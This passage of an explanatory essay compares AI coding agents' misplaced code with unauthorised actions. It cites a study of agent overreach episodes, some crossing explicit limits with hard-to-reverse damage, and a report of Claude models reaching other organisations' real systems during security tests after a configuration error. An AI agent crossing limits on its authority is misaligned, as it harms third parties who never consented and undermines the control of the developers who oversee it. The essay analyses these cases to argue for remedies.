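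The consequences differ too. The developer can move a misplaced function before she merges it. OpenAI quickly closed its pull request, but other participants had already read it and used the method in their own record submissions. Tang and colleagues' study includes 11 episodes in which the damage was hard to reverse. Most of these involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on its authority, and five affected something outside the project. Only about 3% of the 1,361 episodes with easily reversed damage affected anything outside the project.

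Whether an agent had permission to act does not depend on how innocent it was. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error made this false. Whatever Claude believed, the owners of those systems had not agreed to the access. An agent that gets a path wrong may also write into a different project, where it has no permission to write.

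Much overreach in ordinary coding also looks more like misunderstanding than defiance. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, 39% of the episodes of overreach also involved misread intent. A developer who finds a stray folder therefore has little reason to suspect that her agent would attack a sandbox. Putting files in the right place is also no evidence that an agent would respect a ban on deploying.

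Misplaced code and unauthorised actions need different remedies. An agent that misplaces a rule mainly lacks information, and the developer can still catch the mistake in the diff. Information is not enough to prevent an action that only she may authorise, such as changing the live database, so she has to make the agent unable to take it.
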